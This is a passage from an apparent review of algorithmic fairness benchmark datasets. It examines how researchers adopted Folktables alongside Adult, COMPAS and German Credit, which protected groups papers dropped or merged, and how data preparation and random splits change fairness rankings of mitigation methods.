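The five tasks are also less independent than five separate datasets would be. They share many features and draw on the same respondents, so a 25-year-old with a job can appear in four of them (income, mobility, employment and travel time). Doing well on all five is better evidence for a method than doing well on one, but weaker evidence than doing well on data from five different sources.

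#### A prediction nobody needs

The most persistent objection to the tasks is that no institution decides anything by guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000. Some researchers have tried to find uses for such predictions. The TableShift paper points out that income determines who can receive food stamps and Medicaid, and that predicting it has obvious commercial value. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) suggests that an employer could predict a new employee's salary, and that city planners could use ACSTravelTime to improve traffic routes. The same paper says it is debatable how sensible the existing fairness datasets are.

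None of these uses fits the income task well. A benefits office normally checks an applicant's income instead of predicting it, and an employer sets the salary. Advertisers do estimate incomes, but it is hard to say whether a person gains or loses from a high estimate. The other tasks have the same difficulty. A prediction that someone has public health insurance or a long commute is neither good nor bad for them until somebody acts on it. Researchers can still measure the gap between groups, but they cannot say what harm a smaller gap would prevent.

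This matters little when testing whether an algorithm reliably equalises selection rates, but it is very important to Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud detection company Feedzai. They argue that fairness datasets should come from real decisions with serious consequences, preferably ones in which institutions already use machine learning, so that researchers can compare new methods with existing practice.

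Bank Account Fraud, proposed as an alternative, is based on real online applications to open a bank account. If a model predicts fraud, the bank rejects the applicant. The collection has six datasets of a million rows each, covering eight months, and only about 1% of the applications are fraudulent. Each dataset contains different, deliberately introduced biases, so researchers can test how well a method handles them.

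The bank records behind Bank Account Fraud were too sensitive to publish, so Jesus and colleagues added noise to them and trained a generative model to produce artificial applicants with similar statistics. The protected attributes they list are age, income and employment status, not sex or race. Bank Account Fraud includes a decision, which Folktables lacks, but Folktables has real respondents and records both their sex and race.

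## Which datasets researchers used after Folktables, 2022 to 2026

By 2023, Folktables was the second most used dataset in fairness papers at two leading conferences, close behind Adult, the dataset Ding and colleagues designed it to replace. Researchers in software engineering, however, seem to have used it rarely, and some papers from 2026 still test new methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit without Folktables.

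### A recount of papers from 2023

Simson and colleagues first examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers on tabular classification published between 2014 and June 2021. To see whether researchers' habits had changed since, they repeated the count for the 2023 proceedings of FAccT and ICML.

| Dataset | Usages up to 2021 | Share | Usages in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84 | 30.0% | 13 | 20.3% |
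| Folktables | – | – | 10 | 15.6% |
| COMPAS | 69 | 24.6% | 8 | 12.5% |
| Communities and Crime | 12 | 4.3% | 5 | 7.8% |
| German Credit | 26 | 9.3% | 4 | 6.2% |
| Law School | 12 | 4.3% | 4 | 6.2% |
| Bank Marketing | 9 | 3.2% | 3 | 4.7% |
| Credit Card Default | 4 | 1.4% | 2 | 3.1% |
| Student Performance | 1 | 0.4% | 2 | 3.1% |
| All others | 63 | 22.5% | 13 | 20.3% |

The source lists only datasets used at least twice in 2023. The last row is calculated from its percentages. Since 13 usages are 20.3% of the total, the total is 64, which leaves 13 usages outside the list, each of a different dataset.

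Simson and colleagues conclude that dataset use "remained highly similar", with Folktables "complementing but not retiring Adult". They do not add up the shares of the three old datasets, but the sums suggest a larger change:

$$\frac{84+69+26}{280} \approx 64\% \qquad\qquad \frac{13+8+4}{64} \approx 39\%$$

These percentages are not directly comparable. The earlier count covers only tabular data, from seven conferences and many workshops. The 2023 count covers group fairness papers from two conferences with "fair" in the title, whatever kind of data they used. Including papers on photographs or text would lower the old datasets' share even if researchers working with tabular data used them as often as before.

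However, this can explain only part of the fall. All nine datasets listed for 2023 are tabular, so at most 13 of the 64 usages involved other kinds of data. Leaving out all 13 raises the old datasets' share to 25 of 51, or 49%, which is still below 64%. With so few usages, the margin of error on this share is about 14 points, so the remaining 15-point fall is only just larger than chance could explain.

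Folktables alone could account for the change. If all ten of its usages had gone to the three older datasets instead, they would have had 35 usages, which is 55% of 64 or 69% of 51. The earlier figure of 64% lies within that range, so the counts give little sign that researchers were also moving to other data. Adult and Folktables together made up between 36% and 45% of usages in 2023, compared with 30% for Adult before. Researchers at these two conferences may therefore have relied on US census surveys more than in the past.

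The totals also cannot show whether the papers that used Folktables used Adult as well. The counts would be the same if all ten did or if none did. They do show that researchers as a group had not stopped using Adult.

COMPAS's share fell by about half, although Folktables has no task about courts. Bao and colleagues' criticism of the dataset may have had some effect, but eight usages are too few to be sure. People who publish at a fairness conference such as FAccT are more likely than most to have read that criticism, so the change may well have been smaller elsewhere.

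### Software engineering and federated learning

Hort and colleagues found that only three of the 324 bias mitigation papers that ran experiments used the American Community Survey, the source of the Folktables data. Their last search was in July 2022, less than a year after Folktables came out, so the low number is mostly due to timing.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, cover a longer period. They searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for computer science papers that mention both "software" and "fairness", and updated the search in September 2025. They selected 95 peer-reviewed studies from the 1,722 results. The earliest is from around 2017, and most develop ways to find or reduce unfairness in software.

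*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) covers 48 papers. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. For example, banks in different regions could train a loan model together while each kept its own customers' records.

The last column of the next table shows the number of papers that used Folktables divided by the number that used Adult. This ratio makes the surveys easier to compare, because they cover different kinds of papers and some don't report how many they cover.

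| | Papers | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit | Folktables | Folktables per 100 Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation, to July 2022 (Hort and colleagues) | 324 | 249 | 166 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| FAccT and ICML, 2023 (Simson and colleagues) | not given | 13 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 77 |
| Federated learning, to 2024 (*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*) | 48 | 32 | 12 | at most 1 | 5 | 16 |
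| Software fairness, to September 2025 (Nepomuceno and Petrillo) | 95 | 48 | 30 | 37 | at most 5 | at most 10 |

Nepomuceno and Petrillo do not list Folktables among the nine most common datasets. The ninth appears in five studies, so Folktables presumably appears in at most five. Many of the 95 studies may be older than Folktables, which would explain part of the difference from the 2023 recount. That recount appears to be the latest for fairness conferences, so nobody can yet compare the two fields over the same years.

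German Credit is the second most used dataset in software fairness research, ahead of COMPAS, but it was used half as often as COMPAS at FAccT and ICML. The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US survey of medical care use, appears in 18% of the software studies and 4% of the papers Hort and colleagues reviewed. For Bank Marketing, the figures are 28% and 12%.

The AIF360 toolkit probably explains some of this. Narla describes a 2023 comparison of seventeen mitigation methods by Chen and colleagues, who used the five datasets that come with AIF360: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS. These are five of the six most common datasets in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's mapping. AIF360's developers may have included some of them because they were already popular, but that doesn't explain MEPS well, which was rare in bias mitigation research as a whole.

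German Credit may rank high because software engineers often test for discrimination by changing a person's sex or age in the input and checking whether the prediction changes. A model trained on the dataset's 1,000 loans is enough for this test. However, the test cannot detect sex discrimination in German Credit, because the file does not reliably record sex.

Recent software papers use similar datasets. *FairRF* (2026), which proposes a mitigation method, uses the same five as Chen and colleagues. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) also takes its five datasets from AIF360, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. None of them includes Folktables, which had been available for more than four years by then. Three papers are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the age of the studies is not the only reason Folktables is missing from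 the mapping.

#### Federated learning needs divided data

Folktables seems particularly well suited to federated learning because its records are already divided by state, and each state can represent one organisation. Researchers have to invent the divisions in the older datasets. In one experiment, they split COMPAS among ten imaginary participants so unevenly that white defendants with no new arrest made up about 40% of one participant's data and 10% of another's.

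About two-thirds of the 48 papers use Adult, which the survey calls overused, and only five use a Folktables task. According to the survey's table, three of those five use it instead of Adult and two use both. German Credit is nearly absent, probably because dividing its 1,000 loans among ten participants would leave each with only 100.

### Other candidates for replacement

Folktables can replace only Adult, because none of its tasks concerns lending or criminal justice. Other datasets could replace German Credit and COMPAS, but there is less evidence about their use.

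For lending, researchers can use the mortgage application data that US lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. Unlike German Credit, these data include rejected applications. Researchers can also use Bank Account Fraud, the collection by Jesus and colleagues. The 2023 recount lists neither among the datasets used at least twice at FAccT and ICML that year. It is weak evidence of their later use, especially for Bank Account Fraud, which was still new. Narla's tests include loans from Lending Club, an online lender, and agricultural loans from the US Small Business Administration. Narla replaces Adult with Folktables and leaves out German Credit, but keeps COMPAS.

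#### Criminal justice data

*A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets* (Zilka, Butcher and Weller, 2022) describes 30 datasets, including COMPAS, and provides datasheets for 15 of them. It covers only tabular data from the United States with records from after 2000.

The Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project is probably the closest substitute for COMPAS. It followed 22,986 adults charged in October 2017 until their cases ended or until the end of 2018. It has 700 variables for each person, including demographics, criminal history, predicted risk and any new charges, arrests or convictions. It also records whether the court released the defendant before trial, which is hard to tell from the COMPAS file.

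The Virginia data still records arrests and convictions instead of crimes. Only three of the 30 datasets contain direct information about criminal activity. In one of these, the Pathways to Desistance Study, researchers spent seven years following 1,354 young people convicted of serious offences. They regularly asked the participants what crimes they had committed and also collected their arrest records. Researchers can use this data to study how often a crime leads to an arrest, but only for serious young offenders.

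Such data takes more work to use than COMPAS. Zilka and colleagues note that the documentation can run to hundreds of pages without explaining what the data is suitable for. The relevant records are often spread across several agencies and hard to link reliably. A short datasheet reduces this work, but researchers who only want to test an algorithm still have little reason to learn about Virginia's courts. Neither the Virginia data nor Pathways to Desistance is among the datasets used at least twice in 2023.

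#### The search for a European benchmark

In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) looked for a replacement benchmark from outside the United States. They wanted freely available tabular data, no more than 25 years old, that covered Europeans and included an outcome clearly good or bad for the person.

A search of the more than 200 datasets catalogued by Fabris and colleagues found only 22 that were tabular and suitable for classification with a good or bad outcome. Fourteen of these were from the United States, three were from Europe, and none were from Africa or Oceania. Two of the European datasets contained data from this century, but one, the Dutch census, requires approval for access. That left Student Performance, which covers pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools.

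Legast and colleagues then trained models on the data for 649 pupils taking Portuguese. Without mitigation, girls and boys had nearly equal selection rates and true positive rates, so a fairness method would have little to correct on these measures. The gap in selection rates between pupils under 18 and older pupils was larger, but pupils are usually older because they have failed before, and past failure is arguably a legitimate basis for predicting exam results. The only dataset that met all the criteria was therefore a poor test of fairness methods.

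The search covered one catalogue and excluded anything that requires an application, so suitable European data may still exist. Its result shows how much requiring free and immediate access narrows the choice of datasets. Legast and colleagues recommend looking beyond open data.

### Why researchers keep the old datasets

Legast and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that researchers should avoid using Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as benchmarks unless they can justify it. Many papers give reasons for using them, but the quality of those reasons varies.

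The most common reason for still using the older datasets is comparison with earlier work. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for methods that estimate how uncertain a prediction is, calls Folktables "the improved version of Adult" but keeps Adult "for parity with prior work". It keeps COMPAS for similar reasons, though it raises concerns about automating criminal justice. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a doctoral dissertation, uses Adult and COMPAS because they are standard, and adds three Folktables tasks because the standard datasets have problems. It also uses the corrected version of German Credit.

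Testing a method on both old and new datasets lets readers compare it with earlier methods and see how it performs on better data. Researchers should need Adult less as results on Folktables accumulate, because they can make those comparisons on Folktables instead.

#### Convenience and size

Toolkits make the old datasets easy to use, and *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* justifies its choice of five datasets by saying that they "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning for fairness research". This is doubtful for Adult, which has missing values.

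Toolkits also affect how researchers use new data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests fairness methods on artificial records that protect the privacy of the people in the original data. It uses Adult and ACSIncome, the Folktables income task, but reduces every dataset to a yes-or-no prediction, partly because the AIF360 toolkit supports such predictions and protected attributes with only two groups. A method that accepts only two groups can make little use of the nine race categories in Folktables.

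*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies advice to people who want to change an automated decision about them. It uses 36 of the 44 datasets in FairGround, the collection that Simson and colleagues assembled. It leaves out the mortgage data and the full Folktables tasks because of their size.

The computation Folktables requires is a weak reason to leave it out altogether, because researchers can easily use fewer rows. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* uses the reduced versions in FairGround, where ACSIncome has 245,683 rows, about five times as many as Adult. *FairlyUncertain* uses only 16,249 rows of the employment task, about a third as many as it uses from Adult.

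#### Popularity as a reason

Some researchers choose a dataset simply because others have. *FairRF* and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* describe their datasets as widely adopted. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025), which lets users weigh eight fairness measures against one another, presents Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and MEPS as benchmark datasets.

*Representation Fidelity* (2026) proposes a way to check whether the data behind a decision matches how the person describes themselves. It uses German Credit partly because Fabris and colleagues had ranked it as the third most used dataset, even though their survey was meant to help researchers find alternatives.

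*Representation Fidelity* also gives reasons for using German Credit that are specific to its subject. The dataset has a single real-world task and a manageable number of clearly encoded features, and the paper argues that the age of the loans and the surplus of bad ones matter less for checking inputs than for scoring credit. These reasons are fair, although the encoding is clear only with the corrected code table. They are also more useful than a statement that the dataset is popular, because readers can check whether its known faults affect the experiment.

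*FairRF* gives a similar reason for using only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit in an experiment that examines two protected attributes at once. Its other two datasets do not provide a second attribute. The reason is sound for Adult and COMPAS, but not for German Credit if the second attribute is sex. Folktables would have provided age, race and sex.

Time pressure may explain some of these choices. Legast and colleagues point out that researchers working to conference deadlines often spend little time choosing data. The reasons they give in a published paper may therefore be justifications they wrote after choosing the dataset.

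## Which groups were left out, and how data preparation changed results

Two papers that use the same dataset can differ in which column they treat as protected, which people they keep and which version of the file they download. Simson and colleagues recorded these decisions for the 280 dataset uses in their main count, spanning 36 tabular datasets and 142 papers published up to June 2021. They found that papers often dropped or merged small groups, and that many gave too little detail to repeat the experiment.

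### Attributes that the law protects

The researchers listed the attributes on which the law prohibits discrimination. They used eight legal sources: human rights documents from the United Nations, Africa, the Arab states, Southeast Asia, the Americas and the European Union, plus US law on lending and EU law on hiring. They then checked which of these the datasets record and which the papers used. For 233 usages, they could tell or reasonably guess which attributes the paper had treated as protected. Some of the counts below come from a short companion paper, *Unveiling the blindspots* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024).

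| Attribute | Legal sources that protect it (of 8) | Datasets that record it (of 36) | Usages that treat it as protected (of 233) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | 17 | 167 |
| Religion | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Disability and health | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Sex or gender, the other attribute that papers commonly test, is also protected in all eight sources. Apart from race, no attribute appears in more than 96 usages.

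None of the 36 datasets records religion, so researchers could not have used them to test methods for religious discrimination. European data protection law restricts the use of information about religion and health, and the US law that makes lenders report mortgage applications does not require them to include the applicant's religion.

Research on race might partly make up for this, since many religious communities are also ethnic ones. But the US government classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. If a model treated Arab American Muslims badly, an experiment with the usual racial categories would count them as white, and the harm would probably be too small to notice in that group's results.

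Researchers' choices explain more of the neglect of disability and wealth. Three datasets include information on disability or health, but no paper used it as a protected attribute. Simson and colleagues suggest that researchers may have avoided disability because it covers many different conditions, which a single column would oversimplify.

Datasets record wealth and other signs of social position more often, but papers usually treat these as ordinary features or as the outcome to predict, as with income in Adult. The researchers attribute this partly to a belief that people deserve their wealth or poverty. Lending also has a more practical reason, since a borrower's wealth affects whether they will repay the loan.

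Race appears in 47% of the datasets but 72% of the usages. Much of this difference probably comes from the popularity of Adult and COMPAS, which both record race and together account for 153 of the 280 usages. Researchers also narrowed the range of discrimination they studied by relying on a few datasets. The recount of papers from 2023 found isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, but still none on religion.

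### Mostly American data

Of the 30 datasets that each come from a single continent, 21 are from North America, five from Europe, two from Asia and two from South America. Simson and colleagues put the US share of FairGround, the later collection of 44 datasets, at nearly 60%. That figure counts each version of a dataset separately, and Folktables alone has ten entries. If each dataset is counted once and artificial data is left out, 10 of the remaining 19 contain only US data.

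Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, examined 128 papers from the FAccT conference between 2018 and 2022 that had human participants from identifiable countries. In 63% of the papers, all participants were from the United States, and in 84% all were from Western countries. The comparable Western share at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, was 76%.

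They also report that 93.6% of all participants were American, but they counted everyone in a dataset once for each paper that used it. This gave 16.6 million American participants, of whom Adult, used in 23 papers, can account for only about 1.1 million. A handful of papers using much larger surveys could therefore produce most of the total, so the share of papers is a better guide to researchers' habits.

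Reuse of public datasets could explain the American majority, since 70% of the papers relied entirely on them. Septiandri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how Western the participants were between these papers and those whose authors collected their own data, but the second group had only 35 papers, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The American focus also affects which methods are useful elsewhere. European datasets rarely record race, so a European bank often could not check whether a method that worked for race in Florida data also worked for its own customers.

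### Racial groups dropped from COMPAS

ProPublica's COMPAS file sorts defendants into six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues checked how 69 papers handled these categories.

| Treatment of the racial categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dropped the defendants in some categories | 38 |
| Merged some categories | 20 |
| Did not give enough information to tell | 10 |
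| Kept the full data | 1 |

Fifty-three papers reduced the COMPAS defendants to two racial groups. The most common approach was to keep African-American and Caucasian defendants and delete everyone else. Other papers kept everyone but combined all defendants who were not African-American into one group. Only the paper that used the full data kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

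These choices also make results harder to compare. A gap between Black and white defendants is a different quantity from a gap between Black defendants and everyone else, because "everyone else" includes defendants who aren't white and has a different base rate from white defendants alone. A table that lists both gaps under "COMPAS, race" compares results for different groups.

#### Why researchers prefer two groups

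Many mitigation methods handle only two groups. With two, the fairness gap is a single difference that is easy to penalise during training. Six groups form 15 pairs, each with its own gap, so researchers must choose whether to reduce the largest gap, the average gap or all of them. Papers often present a method for two groups to keep the notation simple, without showing that it works for more.

A researcher who compares a new method with an older one that handles only two groups must reduce the data to two groups. Simson and colleagues did this in their FairGround experiments, a year after criticising the practice, because some of the seven mitigation methods they compared required it.

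There is also a statistical reason to leave some groups out. The COMPAS file has so few Asian and Native American defendants that they are almost invisible on a chart of its racial makeup, and any error rate calculated for them would be unreliable. A researcher might reasonably leave those rates out of the main results, but that does not justify omitting the groups without telling readers.

#### What merging can hide

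Suppose a model correctly selects 400 of the 600 people with the positive outcome in the majority group. It selects 80 of 100 such people in one minority and 20 of 50 in another. The true positive rates are 67%, 80% and 40%, so the largest gap is 40 percentage points. If a researcher merges the two minorities, the combined rate is 100 of 150, which is also 67%. The gap is then zero, although the model still misses most of the positive cases in the smaller minority.

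Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much such choices can matter on ACSPublicCoverage, the Folktables task about public health insurance. They built models in 61,440 ways and scored each one in 28 ways without changing its predictions. To vary the scoring, they merged the racial minorities or kept them separate, included or excluded certain groups, and used either the full test set or one of six parts of it, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens.

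For 94.5% of the models, the equalized odds difference varied by at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how they were evaluated. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full test set with all groups kept separate, but a perfect 0 under another evaluation. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing how to test it, which the researchers call "fairness hacking".

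Chance probably accounts for much of this range. When the groups stay separate, the score is the largest gap between any two of them, and the smallest group makes up only about 0.01% of the data. If a test set includes only two members of that group with the positive outcome, their true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a gap close to 1 is weak evidence of discrimination. Papers should still report results for the separate groups, because merging them can hide a real gap, but they should include confidence intervals.

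Leaving small groups out of the training data had much less effect and was not among the ten most influential decisions or combinations of decisions in building the models. The most influential decision was how the researchers divided the data into training and test sets, in particular whether they kept the same mix of outcomes or racial groups in both. This alone explained 38% of the variation in fairness scores, and its interaction with the cutoff for a positive prediction explained another 31%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the analysis with five different random seeds.

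### How papers define race

The pattern extends beyond COMPAS. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) covers 60 papers on fairness and race from the first three years of FAccT, 2018 to 2020. Twenty-four of them used specific racial categories, with 14 different sets of categories among them. The most common set, Black and white, appeared in 11 papers. Three papers compared white people with everyone else, and two compared Black people with everyone else.

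Only nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their categories. Three explained how they had classified people of more than one race: one put them in a "mixed" category, one counted them as "other" and one excluded them. None of the papers used exactly the US census categories. One paper in the sample used data with no protected attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no column instead.

Different categories can suit different problems. Skin tone is a sensible choice for studying cameras and face recognition, and comparing Black and white people reflects the history of discrimination in the United States. Abdu and colleagues accept this, and object mainly to the lack of explanation for the choice of categories. Their exact shares may not apply to the whole field, because one person classified all the papers and the papers come from a single conference. But Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories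 in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, also found that researchers paid little attention to justifying their racial categories.

Another 12 papers left the racial groups undefined, to be filled in when someone applied the method. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that fairness methods tend to treat groups as interchangeable, and these papers fit that criticism. The same tendency helps explain why researchers deleted four racial groups from COMPAS, since they lose little by doing so if any two groups will do for testing an algorithm.

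### Seven versions of Bank Marketing

Bank Marketing describes phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell customers a long-term deposit. The task is to predict who signed up. Nine papers in the survey by Simson and colleagues used the dataset, and they prepared it in seven different ways.

The original source offers four versions, and the papers used two of them. One has 45,211 rows, and the other has 41,188 rows and some additional columns. Most papers used age as the protected attribute, but others used marital status or job, and one used both age and job. Those that used age divided customers into two groups in three different ways. One paper did not explain how it handled age, so the researchers assumed it used the most common method. They also ignored differences in the other features, so seven is a minimum.

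To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained 13 models on each of the seven versions. Twelve were standard configurations from AutoGluon, a program that builds prediction models automatically, and one was a logistic regression. The researchers repeated this with ten random splits of the data and ranked the models by accuracy and fairness.

The accuracy measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with the true positive rate:

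$$F_1 = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{true positive rate}}}$$

The researchers measured fairness with what they call equalized odds difference. Their formula compares true positive rates between groups but not false positive rates, so a model could score a perfect 0 and still wrongly select members of one group far more often. *One Model Many Scores*, which shares two of its three authors with this study, uses Fairlearn's version, the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

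#### Comparing the rankings

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, Spearman's version is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s positions in the two rankings. The following made-up example ranks five models on three versions of a dataset.

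| Model | Rank on version 1 | Rank on version 2 | Rank on version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Between versions 1 and 2, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A researcher would choose one of the same two models on either version. Between versions 1 and 3, they add up to 20, and the correlation is 0. Model B falls from second place to last, and the ranking on version 1 doesn't help predict the ranking on version 3.

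On Bank Marketing, the average correlation between versions was 0.747 for F1 score but only 0.04 for fairness. A researcher choosing models by F1 score would therefore pick similar ones whichever version they used, but one choosing by fairness might not. In one run, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

#### How far preparation explains the result

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. A model that treats younger and older customers alike may not treat married and single customers alike, so the fairness ranking can reasonably change with the protected attribute. The average of 0.04 includes comparisons between different protected attributes as well as between different age limits or versions of the file, so it overstates the effect of preparation for anyone who has already chosen a protected attribute.

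Random variation probably contributes too. The best and worst models on the same version differed by an average of 0.10 in fairness, compared with 0.20 in F1 score, so smaller errors can change the fairness ranking. Rankings by demographic parity difference, which uses all customers, not only those who signed up, were more stable. Researchers could separate the effects of chance and preparation by comparing these correlations with those between random splits of the same version.

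The first experiment used ordinary models, but fairness papers mostly compare mitigation methods. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with the methods from Friedler and colleagues' 2019 comparison and measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' selection rates. The fairness rankings were again unstable, so the first result was probably not due only to the choice of models or the unusual formula, although both experiments used a single dataset.

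### The same name for different data

Other familiar names also cover several files. For FairGround, Simson and colleagues treated each version as a separate dataset.

| Name | Versions in FairGround | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 4 | 4,119 to 45,211 rows |
| COMPAS | 3 | 4,743 to 11,757 rows |
| German Credit | 4 | 1,000 rows each, with 21 to 65 columns |
| Law School | 2 | 18,692 and 22,407 rows |

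Several other versions of COMPAS, including one from Kaggle, were left out because it was unclear how they differed from ProPublica's release. Papers that name the same dataset may therefore have tested their methods on different data, so the method with the better score is not necessarily the better one.

Readers could allow for these differences if papers described them, but many do not. Simson and colleagues checked the paper, supplementary material and code for each of the 262 usages that involved a prediction task. They could not determine what the model was predicting in 16% of these usages, or the protected attribute in 9%. They found too little information about the features in 98 usages and had to guess in another 34, together half of the total.

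The researchers found code that reproduced the experiment for only 108 of 280 usages (39%), even though they searched the web when a paper gave no link. They did not count code that contained a new method but not the experiments on it. Such code lets others use the method but usually doesn't show which rows the inventor deleted before testing it.

Even when data preparation is wrong, a full description gives readers a chance to find the mistakes. Ten of 22 papers on German Credit stated that they had taken sex from the data, so Simson and colleagues could identify this well-known error. They recommend that every paper name the dataset version, target, features and protected attributes, and publish the code that prepares the data. FairGround's software makes this easier by downloading each dataset from its original source and applying stated settings that users can change.

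People outside the field can also help with these decisions. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a study that asked members of the public how to design a prediction model. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and were particularly good at preventing the removal of small groups.

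## Whether results on the three datasets hold on other data

The ranking of fairness methods and the amount by which each method narrows gaps between groups often change from one dataset to another. The evidence that methods fail outright on new data is weaker, because several apparent failures disappeared when a researcher excluded very small groups or set up the method differently. On large US survey datasets, one simple method matched or beat every other method tested.

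A result on these datasets can fail to hold on other data in three ways. Suppose method A cuts a fairness gap from 0.20 to 0.05 on Adult, while method B cuts it to 0.10. If B does better than A on hospital records, the ranking has changed. If A still does better there but cuts the gap only from 0.20 to 0.18, the size of the benefit has changed. If A widens the gap to 0.25, it has failed. Rankings matter to people choosing a method, while the size of the benefit and the risk of failure matter to anyone who uses one.

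Papers that introduce a method usually make a claim about how it ranks against other methods. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, for example, presents a method that changes the recorded protected attribute of some people in the training data. Across ten common benchmark tasks, the method reduced three measures of unfairness by 47% to 58% on average, outperforming competing methods by a little over three percentage points. Whether such a lead would hold on other data depends on how much results vary between datasets and between runs on the same dataset.

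### Early comparisons

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, compared four methods on identically prepared data. They used Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS (one for any new arrest and one for violent crime), and exam results for 118 firefighters from a US Supreme Court case about promotions. They ran every method on the same ten random splits and measured fairness mainly by the ratio of the groups' selection rates.

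No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five datasets. This supports the claim that rankings change from one dataset to another, but it is little evidence of how methods would rank on unfamiliar data, since four of the five datasets came from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit and the fifth was tiny.

Friedler and colleagues also found that results for a single method varied greatly between random splits of the same dataset, which they believed nobody had reported before. When they tried to equalise outcomes for men and women on Adult, a method by Zafar and colleagues seemed to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy. But its fairness varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice. If a paper reports only one split, a method can therefore appear to be the best by chance.

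In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) tested reweighing, post-processing for equalized odds, and their own post-processing method on nine datasets, using 100 splits of each. They applied each method to a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). Besides Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the datasets covered bank marketing, loan defaults, school pupils, local crime, heart disease and medical care.

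None of the three methods worked consistently across the nine datasets. Results varied widely in nearly every experiment, and on many splits the model was less fair than without mitigation. Post-processing for equalized odds made practically no difference on COMPAS. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, applying the method at partial strength gave a fairer model than applying it in full. Partial reweighing, for example, moves each person's weight only part of the way from 1 to the value the method prescribes.

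Agrawal and colleagues also derived a formula for the uncertainty of a combined accuracy and fairness score. One term in the variance is inversely proportional to each group's share of the data, so it is ten times as large for a group that makes up 5% of the data as for one that makes up 50%. In their experiments, the uncertainty in fairness was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy. A test large enough to rank methods reliably by accuracy may therefore be far too small to rank them by fairness.

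This is good evidence that a method can fail on some splits, but weaker evidence that it fails on some datasets. The researchers used one fairness measure for each dataset, and the measure varied between datasets. On Adult they used predictive parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions to be correct in each group. Post-processing for equalized odds does not aim for this, and the two goals conflict when base rates differ between groups. In a follow-up experiment on Adult, post-processing made predictive parity worse, as the researchers expected. Some of the differences in results between the nine datasets may therefore come from the choice of measure.

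### How much of the gap is chance

If fairness scores vary this much between splits, some of the unfairness that papers try to remove may also be due to chance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested this by training 101 models on resampled versions of the same training set. Resampling draws rows at random, so some people appear several times and others not at all. They repeated this for ten splits of each dataset: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, the Taiwanese cardholders, three Folktables tasks for California, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas.

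They measured how far the models agreed about each person. If *B₀* of the *B* models predict 0 and *B₁* predict 1, then:

$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

This estimates the probability that two models trained the same way would make the same prediction. With 101 models, the estimate is 1 if they all agree, 0.80 if they split 90 to 11, and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

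For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, it was close to 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which rows were in the training set. Predictions on Adult were more stable, with most people above 0.9, but they were less stable for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models into an ensemble that predicts by majority vote. It makes no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. In another version, each vote comes from an ensemble, which makes the votes more stable and leaves fewer people without a prediction. The table gives the gaps in error rates between groups, in percentage points.

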